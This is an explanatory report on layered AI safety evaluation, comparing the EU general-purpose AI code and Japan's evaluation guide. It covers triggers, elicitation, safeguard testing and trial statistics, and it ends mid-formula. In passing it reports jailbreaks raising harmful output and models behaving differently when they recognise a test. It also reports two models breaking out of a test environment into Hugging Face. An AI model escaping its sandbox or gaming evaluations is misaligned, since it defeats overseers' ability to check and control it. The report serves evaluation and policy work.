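# Layered safety evaluation of AI: a common baseline and additional evaluations for particular sectors

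## What a safety evaluation regime for AI is, and what its layers are

A safety evaluation regime for AI is a set of rules that specify who tests AI, what they test and when, what limit the result has to meet, and what follows from the result. In a layered regime, every covered AI model or product goes through a common baseline of tests. AI used in certain fields, such as medicine, transport or banking, then goes through further tests designed for that field.

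Safety evaluation is layered because one AI model can end up in very different products. Suppose a company develops a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to generate new text, and three customers build on it. A shop uses it in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. A clinic uses it to summarise each patient's record for the doctor before an appointment. A power company uses it to read alarms from the grid and recommend which lines to disconnect. What could a single test of the model, run before any customer builds on it, establish about all three products?

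Testing a model on its own can reveal problems that every customer would inherit, such as explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen or reciting personal data from its training text. It can also measure how often the model gets facts wrong, at least on the questions in the test. But the test doesn't include a clinic's doctors and patient records, or a power grid's operators and alarm feed. It therefore can't show whether the doctors would notice that a summary had left out an allergy, or what an operator would do with a wrong recommendation during a storm.

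### The basic terms

People in the field disagree about what counts as an evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society for its study *Under the radar?* (2024). Some used the term only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others included studies of how a deployed model affects its users or society. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition, which covers any systematic assessment of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of a model or system, before or after release. A regime that covers the use of AI in clinics as well as the models themselves needs this broad definition.

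Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, describe the steps of an evaluation that has a definite question. The evaluators choose a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into something they can observe, and measure it. (They may arrive at the question through open-ended probing, which is also evaluation.) Then they judge the measurement against a norm, a view of what is "safe enough". Measuring an error rate of 2% doesn't establish whether a system is safe. Someone must also decide how many errors are acceptable for the system's use, and the answer will be different for information about a shop's returns policy than for information about a patient's allergies.

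Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that advanced AI is safe, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. In the clinic, a summary that omits an allergy is a hazard. The risk depends on how often omissions happen, how often the doctor catches them, and what the patient then receives. Testing the model alone can, at best, help estimate how often omissions happen.

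*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the word "threat" only for events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and says that a threat can lead to a hazard or be one. An attacker who inserts false text into the power company's alarm feed poses a threat in this sense, and the wrong recommendation that results is the hazard.

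Bengio and colleagues define a model as a program that takes an input and predicts something from it, sorts it into a category or generates new content. Developers may build a larger system around it. A system combines one or more models with other components that make them usable, such as a chat interface. The difference matters for testing because those components change the output. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that users usually interact with a filtered model. Classifiers block some prompts before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the user, and the model may have tools such as a calculator or a search engine. So the shop's chatbot and the clinic's summariser can respond differently to the same question even though they use the same model. Further training by a customer can also override safety features that the developer built in.

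Papers differ in what they mean by "AI system". Weidinger and colleagues use it for a trained model, perhaps with filters, that is ready to go into a product, which is closer to what most others call a model. Anyone who compares results across papers has to check what the evaluators tested.

The remaining term, context of use, means the people, task, setting and procedures involved in a system's operation. EU law addresses it through a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider means it for, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act calls some uses outside this purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the clinic bought its summariser for doctors and the receptionists start reading the summaries to patients over the phone, that probably falls into this category.

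According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineering always begins with scoping the system and its context and identifying the hazards. The developer of a general-purpose model can't fully do this because it doesn't know everywhere the model will be used.

### Testing outputs and testing effects

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts safety evaluations into two categories. Model safety evaluations assess only a model's outputs, including whether it can do a given task, how accurate it is, and what it refuses. Contextual safety evaluations assess what happens in the world when people have access to the model, including what a user can now do, whether an adversary gets past the safeguards, and whether anyone's chance of success goes up.

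CSET gives the example of a concern that a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Evaluators can use a fixed set of biology questions to test whether the model can give technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents. To test whether it would really help someone plan an attack, they can run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and compare how well or how fast the two groups do. A model might score very well on the biology questions and still add little if the same information is easy to find online.

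Both approaches measure proxies for the risk, because evaluators won't carry out a real attack to test it. Contextual evaluations also involve human participants, who are hard to standardise. In a January 2024 uplift study of biological attack planning, discussed by CSET, differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. The models in that study are too old to show what current ones can do, but the difficulty with participants remains. A study can also affect decisions without proving danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

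The line between outputs and effects is not always clear. CSET counts red-teaming, where testers try to break a model's safeguards, as contextual. Weidinger and colleagues treat adversarial testing as a way to measure capability that also shows how hard it is for a person to misuse the model, if researchers observe the tester. It seems better to classify each study by what its result is about than by the name of its method.

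Two papers suggest that one can infer only a limited amount about a model's effects from its outputs. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with comparable capability scores can behave differently enough to produce divergent outcomes for different users, and tests with a single question and answer may not predict behaviour over a long conversation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, health care, software engineering and law where strong benchmark results did not lead to real usefulness. These cases don't show how often a model that scores well is dangerous, because a collection of cases can't establish a rate and these concern usefulness, not safety. They do weaken the inference that a model that scores well will work well in a particular setting, and the clinic would have to make the same inference to conclude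 from a model's safety scores that it is safe to use there.

Output tests are still necessary. They are repeatable and allow comparison between models, and developers can run them before any patient or customer is exposed to the system. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", which seems right.

### The parts of a regime

A test becomes part of a regime when rules specify what is tested, what triggers the test, how it is tested, what result is acceptable, who does the evaluation and what happens as a result. The clinic's summariser can illustrate these rules, with invented numbers.

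- The object is the thing under test. Here it is the whole system, meaning a particular version of the model with its instructions, its link to the records and the screen the doctor sees.
- The trigger is the fact that makes the evaluation compulsory. For the clinic it might be the medical purpose. Elsewhere it might be the amount of computing that went into training, a dangerous capability, or a major change to a product already on sale.
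- The method might be that clinicians compare 1,000 summaries with the full records.
- The acceptance criterion is the limit, say no more than one missing serious allergy in those 1,000.
- The evaluator could be the maker, an independent body or a public authority.
- The consequence might be that the clinic can't switch the system on until it passes, or can use it only for patients with short records.

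A safety evaluation regime needs a criterion for deciding whether a test score is a pass or a fail. It also needs a consequence for failing, because otherwise the maker can sell the product anyway.

A benchmark is a method of evaluation and supplies much less than a regime. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines benchmarks as standardised datasets, tasks and metrics that make evaluations comparable across models and over time. A benchmark ranks models, but the ranking doesn't establish whether the best one is good enough for a clinic, or whether anyone was required to run the test. Even a government evaluator may not rule on whether a system is safe. In early 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote of its own evaluations that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'" (quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute).

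Company policies come closer to being a regime. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. In these frameworks, a developer typically commits to particular safeguards if its models reach particular thresholds, so there is a trigger, some sort of criterion and a consequence. They fall short of a full regime because the company writes the rules, applies them to itself and can rewrite them. In February 2026 most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

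There is some evidence that making evaluations compulsory would make a difference. Experts who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 reported that evaluation results did not always change what companies released. Reuel and colleagues checked 186 reports that developers had issued with new models for evaluations of social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. They found the reporting sparse, often superficial, and in decline for bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers told them that such disclosures get low priority unless the disclosures help with adoption or compliance. This is fairly direct evidence of what happens to tests that nobody requires, but the study left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK institute on subjects like biosecurity, so it can't establish how seriously developers take catastrophic hazards.

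Older industries have regimes with all six parts, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from several of them, including American car safety. A 1966 law led to a federal agency that enforced standards and kept measuring vehicles on the market. By the early 1980s, its monitoring had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires. A regime also needs some way to revise its criteria, as the changing idea of a safe car shows. The industry first blamed drivers, but attention later moved to how well the car protects its occupants in a crash and then, in Europe, to pedestrians and cyclists too.

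The same paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Developers deliberately leave generative AI open-ended, and the same input can produce different outputs on different days. It is hard to write an acceptance criterion for a product with no fixed purpose. The paper concludes that evaluation cannot be "one size fits all", and that even tests before release must account for where the system will be deployed.

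### Three meanings of "layer"

Proposals for layered evaluation define "layer" in different ways. Some divide evaluation by what is tested, starting with the model, then the system with its users, then society. Others divide it by type of hazard, with separate test suites for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control (AI that operates outside anyone's control). Still others divide it by sector. The same evaluation can fall under all three divisions, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

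The 2023 framework of Weidinger and colleagues is the best-known way of dividing evaluations by what they examine. Its layers are capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In their example of misinformation, evaluators at the capability layer measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the people are and whether the product labels its content as synthetic. At the systemic layer, they study the effects on public knowledge and trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. Each layer adds context, and evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once.

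The framework came with a survey of evaluations that existed in October 2023, most of which were at the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues' 2025 paper cites a related count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations covered human interaction by December 2023, and fewer than 10% covered wider context. Those figures are three years old and the field has grown much since, so they explain why people began to ask for layers better than they describe current evaluations.

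*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides the layers differently. It proposes governance audits of the company that develops a model, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that others build on the model. An audit is broader than an evaluation, since it can cover an organisation as well as its products. A model audit would produce a report on the model's limitations, the application auditor would check whether the product stays within them, and logs from the product in use would go back to the developer.

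This blueprint is a direct precursor of the baseline-plus-sector design, because Mökander and colleagues wanted governance and model audits to be obligatory for every developer and application audits to be more selective. They gave a good reason to audit applications as well as models. A strong score on TruthfulQA, one of the tests they discuss, does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised domain, even though the test has 817 questions across 38 domains, including health care. They also noted that application auditors typically need expertise in the field, and suggested that audits of new medical devices could be added to the testing that such devices already undergo. But they deliberately left aside who should audit and how to ensure that audits lead to action, so their plan for evaluations still lacks two parts of a regime as described above, a settled evaluator and a consequence.

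Work on the most capable models often divides evaluation by hazard, but it uses the term "systemic risk" in two senses. Bengio and colleagues mean risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, which is similar to the systemic layer proposed in 2023. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. A model that could help with a pathogen might well pose a systemic risk in the EU's sense even if nobody has studied its effects on society at large.

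The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025) is an example of dividing evaluation by sector. It announces a "multi-layered evaluation framework" in which working groups on data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against set requirements) serve all fields, while other groups develop evaluations for health care and robotics. Law and industry guidelines already cover those two fields, so the institute wants its evaluations to be consistent with them. The institute's concept of safety is broad, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency, so the common part of such a regime would be broad too.

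### A benchmark that mixes the three

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent design with three tiers, running from general risks to particular industries. The fundamental tier has seven pillars, six about harmful content such as hate or privacy violations and one about AI agents that act on their own. The extended tier has five, which cover robots and other embodied AI, AI in science, social risks, environmental risks, and catastrophic and existential risks. The industrial tier has eight, each for a different field, including health care, finance, education and infrastructure. The team splits these 20 pillars into 94 narrower dimensions and has applied them to 22 language models.

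The results support having more than one tier. On harmful content, most models almost never gave a bad answer to a direct request. On the science tests, which cover hazardous biology and chemistry among other subjects, direct requests succeeded roughly a quarter of the time. The two sets of questions differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a regime that stopped at the fundamental tier would have missed most of the failures on the science tests. Testing only direct requests would also have missed many failures. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate of harmful content from 1.33% to 30.47%.

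The benchmark's layers, though, mix the three meanings. The extended tier covers both types of hazard and effects on society, while the industrial tier covers sectors. In all three tiers, the benchmark ranks language models. The clinic could learn from a good rank on the health care pillar that the model responds acceptably to prompts on medical themes, but the rank doesn't cover the clinic's own records, filters, screens and staff. In CSET's terms, the benchmark is mainly a model safety evaluation, even where its subject is an industry.

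Medicine appears both in the health care pillar of the industrial tier and in the science tests, which have categories for medicine, pharmacy and psychology. The pharmacy questions draw on a catalogue of commonly misused drugs. It takes specialists to write this material, but it still doesn't evaluate AI as used in a pharmacy. A hospital pharmacist may need a frank answer to a drug question that, in a general test, the model should refuse because the user is an anonymous stranger.

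The biological weapons test also belongs in the baseline, even though it involves biology and needs experts, as the clinic's evaluation does. It measures what a malicious person could do with the model, and it is triggered by what the model can do, or might be able to do. That person has no reason to go through the clinic's summariser when the same model is available elsewhere with fewer filters, so the case for the test would be just as strong if the clinic cancelled its contract. The shop and the power company rely on the test as much as the clinic does.

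The clinic's evaluation is needed only because the system is used in a clinic. It tests whether doctors with real records and ten minutes per patient make worse decisions when a summary is wrong. A model with no knowledge of pathogens could fail it badly.

Some hazards need tests at both levels. The baseline evaluation covers whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A sector evaluation is still needed to test whether an intruder could use the power company's alarm feed to make its system recommend cutting off a hospital, because that depends on the particular system and grid and can't be determined from the baseline result.

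## The common baseline: what is tested, when, and against what limit

The EU and Japan each have a general baseline for AI, but the two have little in common. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is for the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is for anyone who develops or provides a product built on a large language model, and most of its ten headings concern everyday faults such as offensive, biased or invented answers. A revised version, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), was published in Japanese in July 2026 and adds an eleventh heading for AI agents, which are systems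 that plan and act through software tools with little supervision.

The Japanese guide and the EU code are both voluntary, but the EU code is tied to legal duties under the AI Act. Those duties, which apply to providers of general-purpose models, took effect on 2 August 2025, and a provider can meet them by following the code or in some other appropriate way, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The European Commission couldn't enforce the duties for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information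 on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 for certain systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So in December 2026 the EU can enforce a baseline for the most advanced models, but the Act's extra requirements for high-risk uses don't apply yet.

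### Choosing the risks

Take the company whose language model ended up in the shop, the clinic and the power company. If it follows the EU code, it starts with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It keeps those that are systemic in the Act's sense and could spread at scale. Whatever else is on the list, the company has to include four risks:

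- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and uses them to design the tests. If the scenario is a novice who gets stuck at a particular step in the laboratory, the test has to cover that step, not just general biology.

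The Japanese institute started from six values (human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency) and derived its headings from them. Each heading comes with sample questions for the evaluator, along these lines:

- Control of toxic output: does the system refuse to give information that could help terrorists, and does it avoid abusive language?
- Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation: do its answers match the documents it retrieved, and can users tell that a machine wrote them?
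- Fairness and inclusion: does an answer change with a person's sex or nationality when it shouldn't?
- Addressing high-risk use and unintended use: does the system avoid harmful output when someone uses it for a purpose its maker didn't plan?
- Privacy protection: could someone identify a person in the training data by combining several answers?
- Ensuring security: does the system withstand prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the input?
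- Explainability: does it show its sources or its reasoning?
- Robustness: does it give consistent answers to the same question, or to a misspelt version?
- Data quality: are the data accurate and balanced, and is there a record of where they came from?
- Verifiability: do logs and technical documents allow someone to work out later what happened?

For the 2026 revision, the Japan AI Safety Institute reviewed 34 publications on AI agents and extracted more than 200 descriptions of risks. The resulting heading, "observation and control", covers an agent's autonomous behaviour and its interaction with the outside world. Evaluators check whether the operator would notice an agent drifting from the user's goal during a long task, and whether a person could stop it. If the agent controls a machine, they also check that it can't bypass the machine's safety devices.

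The two baselines differ in what they evaluate as well as in the risks they cover. The EU chapter applies to models and not to systems, although providers have to take foreseeable products into account. It therefore has no test for a clinical summary that omits an allergy. An evaluator with the Japanese guide would at least ask whether the output agrees with the records the system retrieved, because the guide covers the data, the model, the finished system and the agent built on it. (The institute has separate guidance for health care.)

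The Japanese guide excludes most effects on people other than the system's users because methods for evaluating them are still under discussion, though it asks evaluators to consider some indirect effects of agents. It therefore mostly leaves out manipulation of a whole electorate, which is a compulsory subject in the EU. An important part of the weapons risk is also missing. Under the guide, evaluators check whether a product gives out dangerous information, and a product can pass by refusing. The EU code requires an assessment of what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

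### What sets off a test

The main trigger in the EU is the amount of computation used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. This trigger is convenient because a company can estimate the number before training starts.

The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter doubted that the threshold would stay useful. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider updating the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring triggers that account for capabilities.

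They worried that the trigger would catch too many models, but it can also miss dangerous ones. A model trained with a hundredth of that computing power, mostly on virology papers and laboratory protocols, could be better than any large model at troubleshooting one hazardous procedure. A regulator would need some other ground to require tests of it. Developers can also make an old model more capable by giving it new tools or letting it reason for longer, neither of which changes its training compute.

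A capability trigger is tied more closely to the danger. For example, a rule could require the full set of tests once a model can find and exploit a certain class of software flaw. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies, and a careless test will miss the capability. A capability trigger would also miss the clinic's summariser if the clinic had built it on a small, old model, which might never reach any threshold for dangerous capabilities but could still leave allergies out of a summary.

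A trigger based on use would cover the summariser, since the clinic's purpose is medical. It would miss a person who wants help with a weapon and declares no purpose. It also does little about what a model does before or outside any intended use. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. A statement of the models' intended purpose would not have led a regulator to expect this.

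Since the three triggers miss different cases, it makes sense to combine them. Compute can serve as an easy first screen, capability can determine how deep the baseline evaluation goes, and use can trigger the sector evaluation. The EU code already has providers combine several triggers internally. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of users with access, or the tools available to the model, and they carry out the full assessment before the model goes on the market. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included such trigger points in an example of the safety framework that the code requires. The Japanese guide has no compulsory trigger but recommends repeated evaluation at reasonable times during development, provision and use.

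### Finding out what the model can do

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring the ability out. To bring it out, a process called elicitation, evaluators might rewrite the prompts, allow more computing time, add tools, or train the model further on the task.

The EU code requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario, and to give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products. For the pathogen scenario, the company would probably use a version of the model without trained refusals, connect it to a search engine and let it try each problem several times. Test teams also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering help to spot software bugs that lower a score. As a guide, the code says at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate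 for most risks and methods.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the code's standard. For example, it found reports of cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could generate, and of weapons tests scored over five attempts. However, a developer may report a technique without using it well. The UK AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and considers current methods often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another.

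If a model completes a dangerous task once, under conditions an attacker could reproduce, it has the ability. Even a hundred failures don't prove that it lacks the ability, because another team might find a better prompt. How much to trust a low score therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

### Testing the safeguards

The model customers get has safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Under the EU code, providers test whether these safeguards work as planned and whether attackers can get around them, including by jailbreaking the model or training it further. Providers report the risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited.

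Both figures are needed because the gap between them shows how much depends on the safeguards. A filter that sometimes fails does little harm if the unprotected model can't help with a pathogen. But if the model can help a great deal, the case for release depends entirely on the filter, and a few days of attacks on it would be too little testing to support a decision. The code therefore ties the depth of testing for each safeguard to how much the decision relies on it. How a company releases a model also matters, because anyone who downloads the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the company's filters.

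The Japanese guide has some useful test cases involving images. A defence that stops a malicious instruction in typed text may fail when the same words appear inside a picture. A sentence and an image that each look harmless can also be harmful together. An evaluator who tested only text would miss both problems.

### Testing behaviour and robustness

Capability tests show what a model can do when pushed, but evaluators also need to know what it tends to do otherwise, which the EU code calls its propensities. The code's list of propensities that can lead to systemic risk includes inventing facts, discriminating, disregarding the law, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals. Providers must also carry out open-ended testing to look for unanticipated behaviour.

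The Japanese guide is more practical about robustness, which means stable behaviour when the input is odd. Evaluators enter the same question several times, rephrase it, add typing errors, blur the image or attach an irrelevant picture. In one example, they show the system a picture of a custom from country A and ask it to explain this custom of country B. The system should correct the question. A clinical equivalent might be a doctor asking about the penicillin allergy of a patient who is allergic to latex, not penicillin.

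For agents, the guide separates checking the design from checking the running system. An evaluator can confirm from the specification that the agent has no permission to delete files. Testing the emergency stop requires running the agent in a realistic environment, letting it start a risky task, and checking whether the alarm goes off and the operator can halt it, which the power company would want to do before a storm.

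### The limit, and what a clean run can establish

Neither baseline sets a common numerical limit. Under the EU code, each provider defines risk tiers for its own models. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The provider adds a safety margin in case the tests missed some ability, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. It can express the estimated risk in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Two providers could therefore find the same ability in their models, reach different decisions and both comply with the code.

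The Japanese guide is vaguer still. Evaluators are supposed to measure how toxic the system's output is and then ask whether there are any problems with the score, but they must decide for themselves what counts as a problem. The vagueness makes sense for a guide that covers everything from shopping assistants to industrial robots, but it means a regulator couldn't use the guide to fail anyone.

Even with a precise limit, evaluators need a surprising number of trials to show that a system meets it. Suppose the system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The evaluators run n trials, which are independent of one another and representative of real use. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

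(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. (The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996.)

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. A thousand wrong answers about returns from the shop's chatbot would be a nuisance, but a thousand missing allergies at the clinic could cause deaths. The evaluators would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

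The clinic's hypothetical criterion from earlier, at most one missing serious allergy in 1,000 summaries, is weaker than it looks. After one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 4.7/n, so a system that just passes could be omitting a serious allergy in almost five of every 1,000 summaries.

The formula also depends on the two conditions, and real tests often don't meet them. Suppose the evaluators write 30 questions and use software to produce 100 variants of each. That gives 3,000 prompts, but if all the variants of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the results may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound is then about 10%. Attackers violate the other condition because they don't behave like a representative sample of users. They look for inputs that work, and they can keep trying. With a failure rate of only 0.1%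 per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Under the EU code, a provider's report must contain at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help the AI Office understand the test, and it can ask for more. But they provide almost no evidence of safety because, by the same arithmetic, five examples without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

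### Deciding, and testing again after a change

Under the EU code, a provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. The provider explains its decision in a report that the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The code doesn't require the office's approval before release.

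The report also has to describe the conditions under which the provider's reasons would no longer hold. This is one of the better ideas in the code, because a company that writes "we consider this model acceptable because it can't do X" has committed itself to reassessing the model if somebody shows that it can.

Other grounds for reassessment include further training, new tools, more computing time per answer, serious incidents, near misses, better test methods and material changes in how people use the model. If customers had used the model only for chatbots and then began connecting it to power grids, the provider would have reason to reassess it even though the model itself was the same. When the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months,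 with a few exceptions.

A provider can avoid some of this work, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, by treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It can do this if the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of the relevant capabilities, raises no materially different scenarios, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, even if it never went through the full assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Some exemption is sensible, because repeating months of work for a slightly weaker model would be wasteful. But this one relies on the light benchmarks, and poor elicitation makes a new model look more like the old one than it is. The code requires a margin for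 measurement error, which helps only if the company has a fair idea of how large the error might be.

### Whether the tests measure what they name

The numbers of trials above assume that a trial measures the right thing. Some of the Japanese guide's sample items show how easily a test can drift from its heading:

- One item for misinformation gives different language models the same factual questions and checks that the answers agree. Models that learned from similar text can agree on the same mistake.
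- The items for fairness and inclusion include a score for fluency, which measures whether the output is grammatical. That matters for inclusion, but a system can discriminate in perfect grammar.
- For explainability, evaluators check whether the system displays its reasons. The displayed reasons may not be what produced the answer.

These items are still worth having. The mistake would be to report a good fluency score as a good result for fairness.

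Recent results point to the same problem. Jailbreaks in the 2026 benchmark by Tong and colleagues showed that its direct requests, labelled as harmful content, mostly measured how a model responds to people who ask openly. In the deployments described in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, strong scores didn't lead to usefulness, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a score carries over to real use.

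A score can also be too high because the model saw the questions in training, so the test partly measures memory. The EU code's precautions against this and other flaws include keeping test data out of training, running a test several times under varied conditions and reading through what the model did. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are taking a test.

One way to address these problems is to make tests more realistic. The EU code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A provider can support this by recording how the test environment differs from the real one and by testing in a variety of environments. A test of the power company's system, for example, might replay alarms from past storms, including the duplicates and false alarms, instead of using tidy examples.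 But realistic tests take more time and money, and they must stop short of a real attack.

The other reply is to keep monitoring after release. The EU code suggests user feedback, incident reports, rewards for people who find flaws, and logs that protect privacy. Monitoring also has a statistical advantage, since a popular product is used 3,000 times within minutes. But someone has to notice the failures. A doctor who doesn't know that an allergy is missing from a summary won't report it, and a provider sees little of how people use a model they have downloaded.

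Monitoring also depends on companies passing on what they learn. Providers that follow the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about the model's involvement. 高 reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. Monitoring is probably the best source of evidence on common, moderate harms, but it comes too late for a harm that must not happen even once. Evidence on those harms has to come mostly from tests before release.

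### A short baseline for everyone or a long one for a few

The EU code sets a long baseline for a few companies, while the Japanese guide sets a fairly short one for everybody. A regime could use either or both.

The main reasons for keeping the long baseline to a few models are cost and limited attention. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website can't spend 20 business days with specialists on each of four catastrophic risks, and the model's developer could find out anything the shop would learn, and do it better. The regulator also has limited staff. The code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they had only 5 to 15 providers in mind. If hundreds of models needed the full assessment, the office would probably skim the reports.

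A regime that covers only the most capable models leaves out most of the products that people use. Leaked personal data, prompt injection and made-up answers occur in less capable models too, perhaps more often. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because smaller models below it gain abilities that once required an enormous training run. Companies whose models fall just below the threshold have a reason to keep them there, or at least to report that they do.

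People can complete a short baseline without learning anything. Most of the Japanese sample items are yes-or-no questions, and a manager can tick them all in an afternoon. To be worth making compulsory, a short baseline would need fewer and firmer items, each with a stated number of trials and a limit, at least for faults that matter in any product, such as leaks of personal data or failure to resist common attacks. It could leave fairness in lending or accuracy in medicine to the sector evaluations, where someone can define a fair or accurate answer.

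It seems better to have a short baseline for all covered models and systems and a comprehensive one for the most capable models. The short baseline would include a quick screen for dangerous capabilities. Any model that scored high on the screen would have to go through the comprehensive baseline, however little computing power its training took, so the rule would cover the small virology model. The screen would need public minimum standards for elicitation and occasional checks by someone other than the developer, because otherwise a developer could avoid the comprehensive baseline by testing half-heartedly.

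## The case for extra evaluations in some sectors

Suppose the model behind the clinic's summariser has passed both the short baseline and the comprehensive one. Making the clinic test its product again will cost money and delay its use, so a regulator needs a reason. The argument for doing it has four premises:

1. How much harm a system does depends on its context of use.
2. A baseline evaluation can't reproduce every context.
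3. In some fields the difference is large enough to change the verdict, so a system can pass the baseline and still be unacceptable there.
4. People with knowledge of the field can specify the missing tests and judge the results.

If all four conditions hold for a sector, there is a good case for a sector evaluation. If the third fails, the extra tests add expense and only confirm the baseline result. If the fourth fails, a regulator can demand a sector evaluation, but nobody will know how to write a good one.

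### Harm depends on where people use the system

A rough estimate of monthly harm multiplies four numbers:

harm = n × e × u × h

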